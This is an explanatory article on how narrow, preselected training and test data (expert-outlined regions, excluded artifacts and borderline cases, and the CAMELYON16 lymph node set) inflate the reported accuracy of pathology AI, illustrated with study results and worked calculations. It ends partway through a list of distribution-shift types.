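# Why diagnostic AI trained on preselected, narrow datasets underperforms in pathology practice

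## What does a pathologist do with a specimen, and what does a model get to see?

Pathology is the branch of medicine that identifies disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. When a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue, a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope and writes the report that treatment depends on. Over the past decade or so, researchers and companies have built AI models that analyze digital images of those slices. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2023) reports that such research in PubMed, an index of medical research, increased more than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2022. Some of the researchers whose work it reviews claim better than human performance. Adoption in hospitals has lagged well behind the research, and one reason the paper gives is that a model can do well on its developers' own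 data but poorly on slides from elsewhere.

Much of the suspected explanation for this underperformance is how developers chose the training data. Many trained their models on regions that an expert had already picked out from clear-cut cases, and allowed only a handful of diagnoses as answers. Following a specimen through an ordinary laboratory makes it easier to see what this leaves out.

Practice here means diagnosing patients' tissue in routine care. American readers may take "clinical pathology" to mean something else. The American Board of Pathology's *Clinical Pathology Content Specifications* (2026) covers blood banking, chemistry, blood diseases and microbiology. Yale Medicine's *Anatomic Pathology* places tissue under anatomic pathology instead, along with cervical smears and autopsies.

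### One biopsy, from needle to report

When a blood test shows that a man has a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein the prostate makes, a urologist may take a dozen needle cores from the gland, each a thread of tissue about a millimeter thick. Tissue starts to decay once it loses its blood supply, so the cores go into a formaldehyde solution, which links the proteins together and holds the cells in shape. Someone describes the specimen by eye and, if it is large, such as a length of colon, chooses which pieces to put under the microscope, because nobody can examine all of it. Technicians then replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, set it in a block and shave off sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimeter thick, so a single section shows well under one percent of a core. They stain the section with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which turn the nuclei blue-purple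 and most of the rest pink, and put a thin cover on top.

Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, explain these steps to computer scientists and describe the damage each can do. Surgical cautery burns the tissue, poor fixation distorts the cells, cutting leaves folds, the stain takes unevenly, and air bubbles get under the coverslip. Pathologists call these marks artifacts. They seldom stop a pathologist, who can usually have the coverslip replaced or ask for a fresh section from the block, but a program has to work with the image file as it is.

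Some laboratories then scan the slide to make a whole-slide image, a digital copy of the entire glass slide that a viewer can pan and zoom like an online map. A large sample scanned at high resolution can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side, or ten billion pixels in total, and produce a file larger than ten gigabytes. Most slides are never scanned. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy* (Maira, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than about 10% of clinical laboratories have replaced the microscope with scanned slides or intend to.

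Reading a slide is partly a search. The pathologist begins at a magnification of 2 or 4 times to see how the glands are arranged, then goes up to 20 or 40 times to look at single cells. Maira and colleagues recorded this process with a camera fitted to an ordinary microscope. Pathologists usually covered the whole slide at low power and typically zoomed in on areas they had already covered. Each slide took from under a minute to several minutes.

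Pathologists can miss a tumor when they search a slide. *PathoGaze1.0* (Thai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements, panning and zooming of 11 pathologists as they checked 397 lymph node slides for the spread of breast cancer. Each reading took about a minute on average. One reader found a cancer deposit 0.81 mm across after moving through 175 views of the slide, but got a 0.28 mm deposit on another slide wrong after 135 views. A different reader never looked at a 0.27 mm tumor and misdiagnosed the slide. Thai and colleagues sort such misses into four types. In three of them, the reader never brings the tumor onto the screen at a useful magnification, never rests their eyes on it, or rests them there for less than half a second. In the fourth, the reader looks at the tumor at length and decides wrongly.

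The slide alone is often not enough for a diagnosis. Dammak and colleagues point out that ulcerative colitis and a colitis that accompanies diverticula (small pouches in the bowel wall) can look the same under the microscope, and that the clinical context tells them apart. For the man with the prostate cores, the pathologist will want the blood result, the urologist's findings, and any earlier biopsies or past treatment.

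Suppose one core contains a few suspicious glands, too few for a diagnosis. The pathologist can order deeper sections of the block, which may show more, or immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies carry a colored marker to a chosen protein. In the prostate, such a stain can show whether a gland still has the outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lose. This is routine work. *Immunohistochemistry for Prostate Biopsy* reports that 59% of prostate biopsies at one institution got extra stains, mainly in men whose other findings were the least suspicious. Because many departments lack the stains, *Atypical Small Acinar Proliferation* (Arista-Nasr, Martínez-Mijangos and colleagues, 2012) compared them with the cheap method of cutting deeper, using three additional levels from each of 30 biopsies with small suspicious areas.

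Sometimes the pathologist is still unsure after all of it and reports "atypical small acinar proliferation", meaning a small group of suspicious glands that the pathologist cannot call cancer. *Atypical Small Acinar Proliferation* (Leone, Rotker and colleagues, 2015) reports this finding in 1–2% of prostate biopsies, and 30–40% of these patients may turn out to have cancer on a repeat biopsy. So even without a firm diagnosis, the urologist learns that the patient needs watching.

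Pathology reports often contain hedges such as "cannot exclude". Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found expressions of uncertainty in 35% of 1,500 reports, and the 76 physicians they surveyed assigned widely different probabilities to the same phrases. Difficult cases are also common. In a British study of 2,024 cases by Evans, Kimani and colleagues (2024), *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, 20.4% counted as difficult to report, or about 12% without the 200 kidney cases, all of which the team classed as difficult. Some pathologists with low confidence in a diagnosis said they would want further stains or a colleague's view before reporting.

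### The same biopsy as training data

Suppose a research group collects the man's biopsy for a dataset. Before it trains or tests a model, the group curates the data, which means choosing, cleaning and excluding material. Curation has seven points at which it can remove part of what the pathologist worked with.

1. The case may never enter. Only scanned slides can, and most slides stay on glass. Compilers also tend to draw on existing collections, and Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, warn that people typically assembled those for some other purpose, which skews the selection in ways that are hard to correct afterwards. Reuse spreads the skew. The lymph node slides that Thai and colleagues used belong to CAMELYON16, a public set of 399 slides from two Dutch medical centers,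 and 63% of studies on tumor spread to lymph nodes had used it as of 2024.

2. Slides drop out of the cases that remain. The man has a dozen cores, some deeper sections and some extra stains, and the dataset may hold one routine slide. Evans and colleagues were studying human readers, and even they picked representative slides for some large surgical specimens and left out every special stain for the digestive-tract cases. If the slide that decided the diagnosis stays behind, the label "cancer" can end up on a slide that contains none.

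3. An expert may outline the telling glands and discard the rest of the slide. The outlined part is a region of interest, the part that someone, or some program, has marked as relevant to the diagnosis. Developers can avoid this step by training on one label for the whole slide.

4. Compilers remove artifacts: pen marks, folds, blurred areas, sometimes the whole slide.

5. An uncertain diagnosis has no clean answer to train on, so the compilers drop the case or force it into a category. Thai and colleagues ran into a version of this. They let their readers answer "atypical", but the CAMELYON16 slides carry only tumor or normal labels, so they had to map the "atypical" answers onto whatever label the slide already had.

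6. Rare diagnoses disappear because there are too few of them. Developers can show a model its few examples more often, or make mistakes on them count for more, but Dammak and colleagues note that both remedies run out when the examples are too scarce. One of the breast cases in Evans and colleagues' study turned out to contain no metastasis (spread of cancer from elsewhere) but a tumor of the immune system's own cells. In a set with the labels "metastasis" and "no metastasis", that case sits with the healthy ones.

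7. The clinical context stays in the hospital's records. The blood result, the earlier biopsies and the urologist's findings do not travel with the pixels.

### Training, testing and one hundred biopsies

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, its label set. For the prostate biopsies, the labels might be cancer and no cancer, and the model will assign one of them to any tissue it is given.

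A whole-slide image is too large for most models to process at once, so developers cut it into small square tiles. With tiles of 224 pixels a side, the ten-billion-pixel slide gives about 200,000 of them, many showing blank glass. At a resolution of 0.00025 mm per pixel, each tile covers a square 0.056 mm across, smaller than many normal prostate glands. The model processes the tiles one at a time, and a further step combines the results into a score for the slide. Asif and colleagues note that such methods usually assume each tile is independent of its neighbors, which is a strange assumption for tissue, where the diagnosis often depends on how the glands are arranged.

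Developers divide the cases into three portions. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on the first portion fit the labels. Developers use the second portion, for validation, to compare versions and settings. They hold back the third, the test portion, until the model is finished, then publish its score on those cases. Each patient's material has to stay in one portion. Tiles from one slide closely resemble each other, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the model can score well because it has already seen similar tiles. Homeyer and colleagues report that a substantial number of published studies make this error. They also recommend taking test cases from different hospitals and using each test set only once.

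Suppose the test portion holds 100 biopsies, 20 with cancer and 80 without. The model gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the developer counts anything above 0.5 as cancer. Say this flags 18 of the 20 cancers and 8 of the 80 others. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Specificity, the share of disease-free cases that a test clears, is 72/80, also 90%. (How far a patient should believe a flag, its predictive value, depends as well on how common cancer is among the people tested.)

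Moving the cutoff improves one measure but worsens the other. At a cutoff of 0.3, the same model might catch 19 of the 20 cancers and raise 20 false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the fraction of all pairs of one cancer and one cancer-free biopsy in which the cancer has the higher score. With 20 cancers and 80 cancer-free biopsies there are 1,600 pairs, so if the cancer scores higher in 1,520 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

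A careful compiler might remove ten biopsies on which pathologists had disagreed. Suppose four were cancers, including the two that the model missed, and six were cancer-free, including five of its false alarms. Of the remaining 90, the model flags all 16 cancers and clears 71 of the 74 others. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 100% and its specificity from 90% to 96%, although the model has not changed.

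### Why developers curate anyway

This happens mostly because labeling is slow, not because researchers are careless. A company can pay a crowd to label ordinary photographs, but outlining cancer on a slide of ten billion pixels takes a trained person a long time. Asif and colleagues mention one group that got fairly accurate results from medical students marking cell nuclei in breast cancer, but when they wrote, it was still unclear whether this approach would work for harder judgments.

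Experts also disagree with each other. In Evans and colleagues' study, 4.8% of individual diagnoses differed from the consensus in a way that would probably have changed the patient's care, and in 514 of those 765 diagnoses the pathologist had given the highest confidence score. A dataset with one pathologist's opinion per case will contain errors like these, and the pathologist's confidence is a poor guide to which diagnoses are wrong. A panel can discuss each case until it reaches a consensus, but dropping the contested cases is cheaper.

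Asif and colleagues think privacy may be the biggest cause of the shortage of public data. If a patient withdraws from a study, developers may also have to remove that person's data from the databases and from every model they trained on it, which nobody yet knew how to do well.

Clean data are also useful for a quick first test, since a model that cannot separate obvious cancer from obviously normal tissue in good images is hardly worth trying on smudged slides and borderline glands. The problem arises when the published score comes from the same sort of dataset. Homeyer and colleagues distinguish training data, which should produce the best possible model, from test data, which should give the most realistic estimate of its performance in routine use. Curation can also make a dataset more varied. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in translational medicine and clinical practice*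 recommends gathering training images from multiple staining batches, scanners and institutions, and having pathologists check that they are representative.

Whether excluding an image does harm depends on what the tool is for. Homeyer and colleagues would remove images that fall outside the tool's intended use but keep artifacts and unusual cases that fall within it, because removing those would bias the sample. They concede that the boundary is unclear, since nobody can say exactly how much blur is too much. Readers could judge the exclusions if every paper listed them, but Asif and colleagues report that papers often leave out this information.

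## Why does choosing the region in advance make a model look better than it is?

Suppose the expert who prepared the prostate dataset outlined the suspicious glands on each slide, and the developers trained and tested their model only on the tissue inside the outlines. The published score then measures performance on an easier task than the pathologist's, because the model doesn't have to find the glands and most of the harmless tissue that resembles cancer has been excluded. The outline itself also provides information, because the expert drew it around tissue that looked suspicious.

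### What the outline does for the model

When a lesion is tiny, finding it is a large part of the work. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the outlined atypical breast lesions (abnormal growths that fall short of cancer) covered a median of 0.17% of the slide.

*BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how trained models' performance changes with the location of the tiles they receive. Each model was given 128 tiles from every slide, either scattered across the tissue or all taken from around one random point, and nothing else changed. Some of the CAMELYON16 lymph node slides contain only a micrometastasis, a cancer deposit no more than 2 mm across. On those slides, the scattered tiles included some tumor in 52.6% of draws, compared with 10.0% for tiles from a single neighborhood. Sensitivity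 was about 64% when the model had every tile, 30% with the scattered sample and 7% with the single neighborhood. By contrast, when an expert outlines the tumor and the tiles come from inside the outline, every sample contains tumor.

The outline also removes look-alikes. An ordinary prostate slide has shrunken glands, inflamed glands and crushed tissue, any of which can resemble cancer in a square a fraction of a millimeter wide. If the expert marks only the cancers and some typical benign glands for comparison, the model sees few of these look-alikes. In *Artificial intelligence-based triaging of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Lucassen, Stathonikos and colleagues (2024) trained a model without preselecting regions. It sorts common nevi (moles) from pigmented skin lesions that need a specialist, and its training data included every slide from each specimen, even those with no lesion. Some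 of its false alarms were ordinary moles with scar tissue nearby, and in some of these the model gave its highest weight to the scar and little to the mole. An outline around the mole would have excluded the scar and probably prevented the error.

Choosing the region in advance also gives the model the benefit of an expert's opinion. Yuan and colleagues tested a model on 444 cases from two hospitals, each with several images, and people had judged whether each image visibly supported the diagnosis. The model gave the correct diagnosis a probability 19.65 percentage points higher when it received an image that passed this judgment than when it received one from the same case that failed. These were separate images, not regions cut from whole slides, so the figure does not transfer directly to outlined glands. But it shows how much a person helps the model by choosing the picture, and tests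 that show a chatbot a single microscope field give it the same help.

In a laboratory, someone would have to outline the region in every new case. A pathologist who has found the suspicious area has already done much of the reading, and pathologists can't outline areas they overlook. In Thai and colleagues' eye-tracking study, one reader never looked at a 0.27 mm tumor and so could not have marked it for a model.

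### From one tile to a whole slide

Suppose a model wrongly flags one clean tile in a thousand. On a set of selected tiles this is a specificity of 99.9%, which would look superb in a paper. Now run it over a whole clean slide, and count the slide as suspicious if the model flags any tile at all. Call the number of tiles N and the false-alarm rate per tile e. If errors on different tiles are independent, the chance that the model clears all N tiles is (1 − e) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

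1 − (1 − e)^N

With N = 5,000 and e = 0.1%, about 99% of clean slides would have at least one flagged tile, and the average clean slide would have five. To keep false alarms to 5% of clean slides, e would have to be near 0.001%, or one tile in 100,000.

| Tiles on the slide | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% | e = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
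| 15,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |

Five thousand tiles per slide is a realistic number, though on the low side. A full-resolution scan has 200,000 tiles, but developers usually discard the blank glass and work at a lower magnification, which leaves far fewer. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from 5,089 tiles per slide in one public collection to 14,950 in CAMELYON16.

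Measured error rates can be far higher than one in a thousand. *Decoding Future Risk* (2026) describes a model that predicts from slides which adenomas (benign growths) will progress. The model wrongly flagged 484 of 20,257 negative tiles, or 2.4%. At that rate, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 91% of clean slides with only 100 tiles each.

That model classified each slide by averaging its tile scores and applying a cutoff of 0.5, instead of using the any-tile rule. This makes a 2.4% error rate almost harmless, but it can miss small lesions. If a lesion covers 0.17% of the tiles, and the model scores each of those 1 and all the others 0, the slide's average is 0.0017 and the slide is classified as clean.

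A compromise is to require several flagged tiles, such as at least ten. With five false alarms expected per clean slide, this rule would wrongly flag only about 3% of clean slides. But a round deposit 0.28 mm across, the size of one that a reader in the eye-tracking study got wrong, has an area of about four tiles if each tile is 0.128 mm wide. It could not reach ten even if the model recognized all of it. Any rule for combining tiles has to trade false alarms against missed small tumors, and a test on selected regions does not measure this trade-off.

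In practice, errors on different tiles are not independent. Neighboring tiles look alike, so a fold or a patch of inflammation will probably set off several false alarms at once, which concentrates them on some slides and leaves others clean. If false alarms always came in blocks of ten, a slide would have 500 separate chances of an error instead of 5,000, and the 99% would fall to 39%. The real rate is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, but the developer has to run the model on whole slides to find out by how much, because a tile-level test can't show it.

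A test on a small number of tiles also cannot show that a model's false-alarm rate is very low. If a model makes no false alarms on n clean tiles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit). A perfect result on 100 clean tiles is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take around 300,000 independent clean tiles with no false alarms, and those tiles would need to come from the sort of tissue that laboratories receive. A team at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center found that training on curated lymph node slides did not prepare a model well for the hospital's own slides.

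### Eleven pathologists and one hundred crops

The calculation applies to searches, where most of the slide is normal. Telling a melanoma from a mole is different because the slide usually has a lesion and the task is to classify it. Cropping the image can still mislead here, because it also takes information away from the people the model is compared with.

In *Deep learning outperformed 11 pathologists in the classification of histopathological melanoma images*, Hekler, Utikal and colleagues (2019) started with 695 lesions that one expert had classified as 350 nevi and 345 melanomas. They scanned only the slides with the routine hematoxylin and eosin stain and cropped the images at random. They trained a neural network on 595 of the crops and tested it on the other 100, which 11 pathologists also classified. Averaged over 11 test runs, the network reached 76% sensitivity, 60% specificity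 and 68% accuracy, compared with 51.8%, 66.5% and 59.2% for the pathologists. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

The pathologists scored a surprisingly low 59.2% on a distinction they routinely make at work, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Pathologists judge a pigmented lesion partly by its overall shape: whether the two sides match, how sharply the edges end, and whether the cells get smaller toward the bottom. A crop shows only a fragment of the lesion, and the readers could not zoom out, move to the next field or order another stain.

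The cropping was random, so no expert had picked the most informative part of the lesion for the network. This is a different shortcut from outlining a region, and it gives the model less help. Some of the crops probably contained too little information for anyone to make a diagnosis, which would help explain why the winning model was wrong on about a third of them.

The study supports the claim that a network can get more information from a small fragment than pathologists can. The abstract includes this qualification ("With limited image information available"), but the title omits it. The result gives no reason to expect the network to outperform pathologists on a whole slide. The network was also not close to usable, since it misclassified 40% of moles as melanoma. The reference standard was one expert's reading, and Hekler and colleagues cite 25–26% disagreement between pathologists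 in this area.

Several of the same researchers then ran the comparison on whole slides, which they called "a less artificial setting". Brinker, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence for histologic melanoma recognition*, tested 18 international experts on 50 melanomas and 50 nevi. The experts averaged 90.3% accuracy, 31 points above the 2019 group, and their majority vote was 98% accurate. Cropping is probably the main reason for the gap between the groups, but the cases were also different and the second group were specialists, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of cropping.

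The models also did well, and the letter includes a direct test of preselection. An ensemble of three networks trained on slides with no markings reached 88% accuracy. When the researchers marked the tumor region on the slides, the same approach reached 92%, and the AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.97. The gain was modest, and the set was small and had no borderline categories, but it moved the model from just below the average expert to just above. *Deep Learning for Skin Melanocytic Tumors in Whole-Slide Images* (Mosquera-Zamudio, Launet and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 28 studies, mistakenly attributes the 92% to the slides without annotation.

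*Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions*, another whole-slide study of pigmented lesions, reports an overall accuracy of 0.64 for its model and 0.65 for practicing US pathologists on the same cases. The human benchmark has therefore been 59%, 65% or 90%, depending on the cases, the readers and how much of the slide they had, and a claim that a model matches pathologists means little without those details. Lucassen and colleagues used 52,202 whole-slide images from 27,167 specimens, far more than either group, with no regions marked. Their model reached an AUC of 0.966 on 4,957 held-out specimens. At a cutoff that detected 95% of the complex lesions, it correctly identified 83% of the common moles, and at a cutoff that detected 99%, it correctly identified 66%.

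### Learning from the diagnosis alone

The Utrecht result depends on multiple-instance learning, a method that addresses much of the criticism of preselected regions. The developer supplies a slide and its diagnosis, and the training process identifies which tiles account for the diagnosis. The slide is a "bag", the tiles are its "instances", and only the bag has a label. The classical assumption, according to *Deep Multiple Instance Learning with Distance-Aware Self-Attention* (2023), is that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance and a negative bag contains none. In cancer detection this is true almost by definition, since a slide is positive if any part of it contains cancer.

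In the simplest version of training, the program scores every tile on a slide with the current model and takes the highest score as the slide's score. It then adjusts the model to score that top tile higher if the diagnosis is cancer, or lower if the slide is clean. It does this for every slide and goes through the whole collection many times.

On a cancer-free slide, the top-scoring tile is the one the current model is most likely to mistake for cancer, so each training pass corrects the model on that tile. Preselecting regions discards this tissue. Scoring a slide by its highest-scoring tile is also the any-tile rule from the calculation above, so training directly targets the whole-slide error rate.

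This method learns slowly, though, because each slide may have hundreds of thousands of tiles and only one of them changes the model (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2021, *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*). The paper cites an earlier finding that the method needed thousands of slides to match models trained on marked regions. An alternative is to label every tile with the slide's diagnosis and train on all of them. This works tolerably where tumor fills most of the tissue, but on lymph nodes with a small metastasis it teaches the model that thousands of normal tiles are cancer.

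Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the single highest-scoring tile with a weighted average of all the tiles, using weights the model learns. One network turns each tile into a list of numbers describing it, and a second, small network scores each tile's relevance. A softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then averages the tile descriptions using those weights and makes a diagnosis from the average. Every tile can therefore contribute to training, in proportion to its weight.

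If a slide has 5,000 tiles and ten of them are tumor, the tumor makes up 0.2% of a plain average. With attention, if each tumor tile's raw score is 5 higher than the rest, it gets about 148 times the weight of a normal tile, and the ten together make up 23% of the weighted average. On a slide of 15,000 tiles with the same ten tumor tiles and scores, their share is 9%. Attention makes small lesions much less likely to be lost in the average, but more normal tiles still dilute them.

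Lu and colleagues trained on only hundreds of slides by using attention and an extra training task that separates the most heavily weighted tiles from the least. To reach an average AUC above 0.9, they needed about 170 training slides for distinguishing three kidney cancers, 419 for two lung cancers, and 289 for finding metastases in lymph nodes. On the official CAMELYON16 test set they reached 0.936 without using any of the tumor outlines that come with the training slides. This is strong evidence that developers don't need experts to mark regions, at least for common cancers. A few hundred slides would still be hard to collect for a rare tumor.

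The method's assumption fits some diagnoses badly. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth in the milk ducts of the breast, is made of the same kind of cells as low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not left the ducts. Pathologists separate the two by extent, with a cutoff of about 2 mm or two duct spaces, so a single tile isn't enough to tell them apart. Basic attention also weighs each tile without regard to its neighbors, so it doesn't directly measure how far a lesion extends.

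### The same model with and without the outline

Hernandez and colleagues made the most careful comparison of region-level and slide-level accuracy, using those breast lesions. They worked with BRACS, a public set of 547 breast slides, and four foundation models, which are large models pretrained on very many images and then adapted to particular tasks. They trained an attention model on top of each foundation model, using only slide diagnoses as labels. They scored it on whole slides, then scored the same trained model on only the tiles inside the expert's outlines. Finally, they trained a separate classifier for each pair of diagnoses directly on the outlined lesions. The ranges below are AUCs across the four foundation models.

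| Decision | Whole slide | Same model, outlined lesion only | Classifier trained on outlined lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or atypical | 0.71–0.76 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Usual (benign) or atypical ductal hyperplasia | 0.60–0.69 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Atypical ductal hyperplasia or carcinoma in situ | 0.66–0.69 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.84–0.86 |

A paper that tested only on outlined lesions would report only the right-hand column. For benign against atypical tissue, that column shows an AUC in the high 0.80s, while the same image features gave 0.71 to 0.76 on slides without outlined lesions. Hernandez and colleagues describe the results on outlined regions as an upper limit, not the performance of a deployable tool.

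Showing the model where the lesion was accounted for only about a quarter of the gain, less than one would expect from the search argument, and the improvement was statistically significant only for distinguishing benign from atypical. Most of the rest required both correct labels for each lesion and a classifier with only two answers to choose from. A classifier trained on the same regions with all seven BRACS diagnoses recognized atypical ductal hyperplasia on only 28–33% of the slides that had that diagnosis. So for subtle lesions, the expert may help the model more by naming each region and narrowing the question than by finding the region.

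The slide labels are part of the problem. BRACS labels each slide by its most severe lesion, and only 39% of the slides with outlined atypical ductal hyperplasia are labeled with that diagnosis. From the rest, the model learns to associate the same tissue with something worse. This problem comes from training on the diagnosis alone, and adding more slides labeled the same way would not necessarily fix it.

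Attention weights did not reliably locate these lesions either. Tiles inside the lesion generally got more weight than tiles outside it, but on 60–73% of the atypical slides, none of the 16 most heavily weighted tiles were in the lesion. The weights located the lesion about as well on slides the model got wrong as on slides it got right, so a heat map that highlights the lesion is poor evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

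The same whole-slide models did much better at simply detecting cancer, separating malignant slides from the rest with an AUC of 0.94–0.95. The region matters very little in other tasks, too. In a test in *MsaMIL-Net* (2025), a program picked out the lesion areas before classification. Compared with using every tile, this raised accuracy from 0.929 to 0.932 on one dataset and from 0.941 to 0.945 on another.

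Yuan and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks. Restricting a model to 128 neighboring tiles lowered its AUC for telling two types of lung cancer apart by only about half a point out of 100. On prostate grading, the same restriction reduced agreement with the reference grades by 18 points out of 100, while using 128 scattered tiles reduced it by less than 2. This is probably because almost any piece of a lung tumor shows its type, while a prostate grade depends on which growth patterns are present across the tissue. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison between tasks, because the 128 tiles were a much larger share of the available tissue in some tasks than in others.

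Tests on tiles are still useful. Boutaj and colleagues scored 19 foundation models on 16 tile-level tasks and 42 slide-level ones, and the two sets of rankings agreed closely overall. The rank correlation was 0.93 when the tiles were combined by a plain average and 0.81 when they were combined with attention. But for any one pair of tasks, typically only one to three of the five best models on tiles were also among the five best on slides. The researchers recommend tile-level tests for drawing up a shortlist and slide-level tests for the final choice.

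## What happens when a model built on a small curated set meets ordinary slides?

Even a test on whole slides can overstate a model's accuracy if the test slides come from the same hand-picked collection as the training slides. Many teams have trained models on CAMELYON16, the lymph node set used in several of the studies above, and the clearest evidence comes from the teams that then ran their models on another hospital's slides.

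### What CAMELYON16 contains

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. To check for this, a surgeon injects a dye or a radioactive tracer near the tumor and removes the sentinel nodes, the first ones it reaches. A pathologist then searches slices of those nodes for metastases, which can be tiny.

*Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition to detect metastases on slides from 399 patients, one slide each, at two Dutch hospitals in Nijmegen and Utrecht. Research teams received 270 slides with the metastases outlined, and the organizers kept 129 for the test. The best of the 32 entries reached an AUC of 0.994. Eleven pathologists who had about two hours for the same 129 slides averaged 0.810, mainly because they missed small metastases. They caught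 only 38% of the slides whose largest metastasis was 2 mm or less. One pathologist who spent about 30 hours reached 0.966. The organizers cautioned that the algorithms still needed testing in a clinical setting.

Most sentinel nodes contain no cancer, so the organizers picked slides by category to get enough positive ones. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the set has 240 slides without cancer, 82 with a metastasis over 2 mm and 77 with one between 0.2 and 2 mm. A technician checked every scan by eye for focus. The organizers left out slides whose only cancer was isolated tumor cells (single cells or clusters no larger than 0.2 mm) because doctors dispute whether such cells matter. The set also has no nodes from the larger armpit operations that some patients need, and no sections from frozen tissue.

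Leaving slides with isolated tumor cells out of a test set raises the score considerably. In *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, Ahmed and Namira (2026) used 492 slides from CAMELYON17, a successor set that includes such slides and draws on five Dutch hospitals. They tested each hospital's slides with models trained on the other four. One classifier that used the full slides had an AUC of 0.931 overall, but only 0.753 for telling slides with isolated tumor cells from clean ones. The slides with isolated tumor cells made up 36 of the 174 positives, and removing them would raise the overall AUC to about 0.98 without any change to the model.

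Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024) continued the curation of these sets in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, reviewing all 1,399 slides in the two sets and removing 49. Of these, 26 showed the effects of treatment, such as scarring and dead tissue, which they thought might interfere with building models, although a model used in a hospital would encounter slides from treated patients. The review also found eight CAMELYON16 slides whose only cancer was isolated tumor cells, so the original exclusion of such slides had been incomplete.

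Despite these gaps, much of the research relies on CAMELYON16. The systematic review *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes* found that 26 of 73 studies (36%) used it, more than any other dataset.

### From the Netherlands to New York and back

Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, ran a well-known comparison between this kind of dataset and ordinary laboratory slides. They gathered 44,732 slides of prostate biopsies, skin specimens and armpit lymph nodes from 15,187 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. They kept slides with air bubbles, folds, burnt edges and blurred scans, and removed fewer than ten, for heavy pen marks. The labels came from the pathology reports, without anyone outlining tumors. The models were trained with multiple-instance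 learning, and a second network combined the ten most suspicious tiles on each slide. On test slides from the same collection, the AUC was 0.991 for prostate cancer, 0.988 for basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and 0.965 for breast cancer in lymph nodes.

For comparison, the team built a second lymph node model the way the CAMELYON16 competitors had, using the 270 public training slides and their expert outlines. They tested both models on both sets of slides.

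| Training data | AUC on the CAMELYON16 test (129 slides) | AUC on the New York test (1,473 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16: 270 slides with tumor outlines | 0.930 | 0.727 |
| New York: about 6,900 slides with diagnoses only | 0.899 | 0.965 |

The CAMELYON16 model's AUC was 20 points lower on slides from New York than on the Dutch test slides. Given one clean slide and one cancerous slide, it ranked the clean one as more suspicious about 7% of the time on the Dutch test and 27% of the time in New York. The New York model's AUC was about 7 points lower on the Dutch slides than on slides from New York.

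The New York slides were probably harder for any model, so it is fairer to compare the two models on the same test. On the Dutch slides, the New York model came within 3 points of the CAMELYON16 model, which was trained on Dutch data. On the New York slides, the CAMELYON16 model was 24 points behind the New York model.

The prostate results show that training on uncurated slides doesn't prevent such losses. When Campanella and colleagues rescanned 1,274 of their prostate test slides on a different company's scanner, the AUC fell by 3 points. The slides were the same, so only the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the digital images had changed. On 12,727 prostate slides that other institutions had prepared and sent in for a second opinion, the AUC fell by about 6 points, mostly because of extra false alarms, while sensitivity stayed high. Doctors tend to send out their difficult cases,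 so some of that loss probably reflects harder diagnoses rather than unfamiliar staining.

### How much of the 20-point drop is due to curation?

Campanella and colleagues concluded that small, well-curated datasets don't capture enough of the variety in real tissue and slide preparation. The drop in performance is large and the test set is big, so there is little doubt that the CAMELYON16 model performed badly on the New York slides. The two collections differed in many ways, so it is harder to establish whether curation was the cause.

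The general name for such a difference between training data and the data a model meets in use is distribution shift. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, divide it into four types. If X is the image and Y is its label, the probability of meeting a given image with a given label is

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

and each of the four terms on the right can change from one hospital to another. All four probably changed between the Netherlands and New York:

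- P(X), the appearance of the images, depends on the scanner and the staining.
- P(Y), how common each label is, went from 40% positive slides in CAMELYON16 to about 25% in the New York collection. This can't explain the fall in AUC, which compares one cancerous slide with one clean slide however many there are of each.
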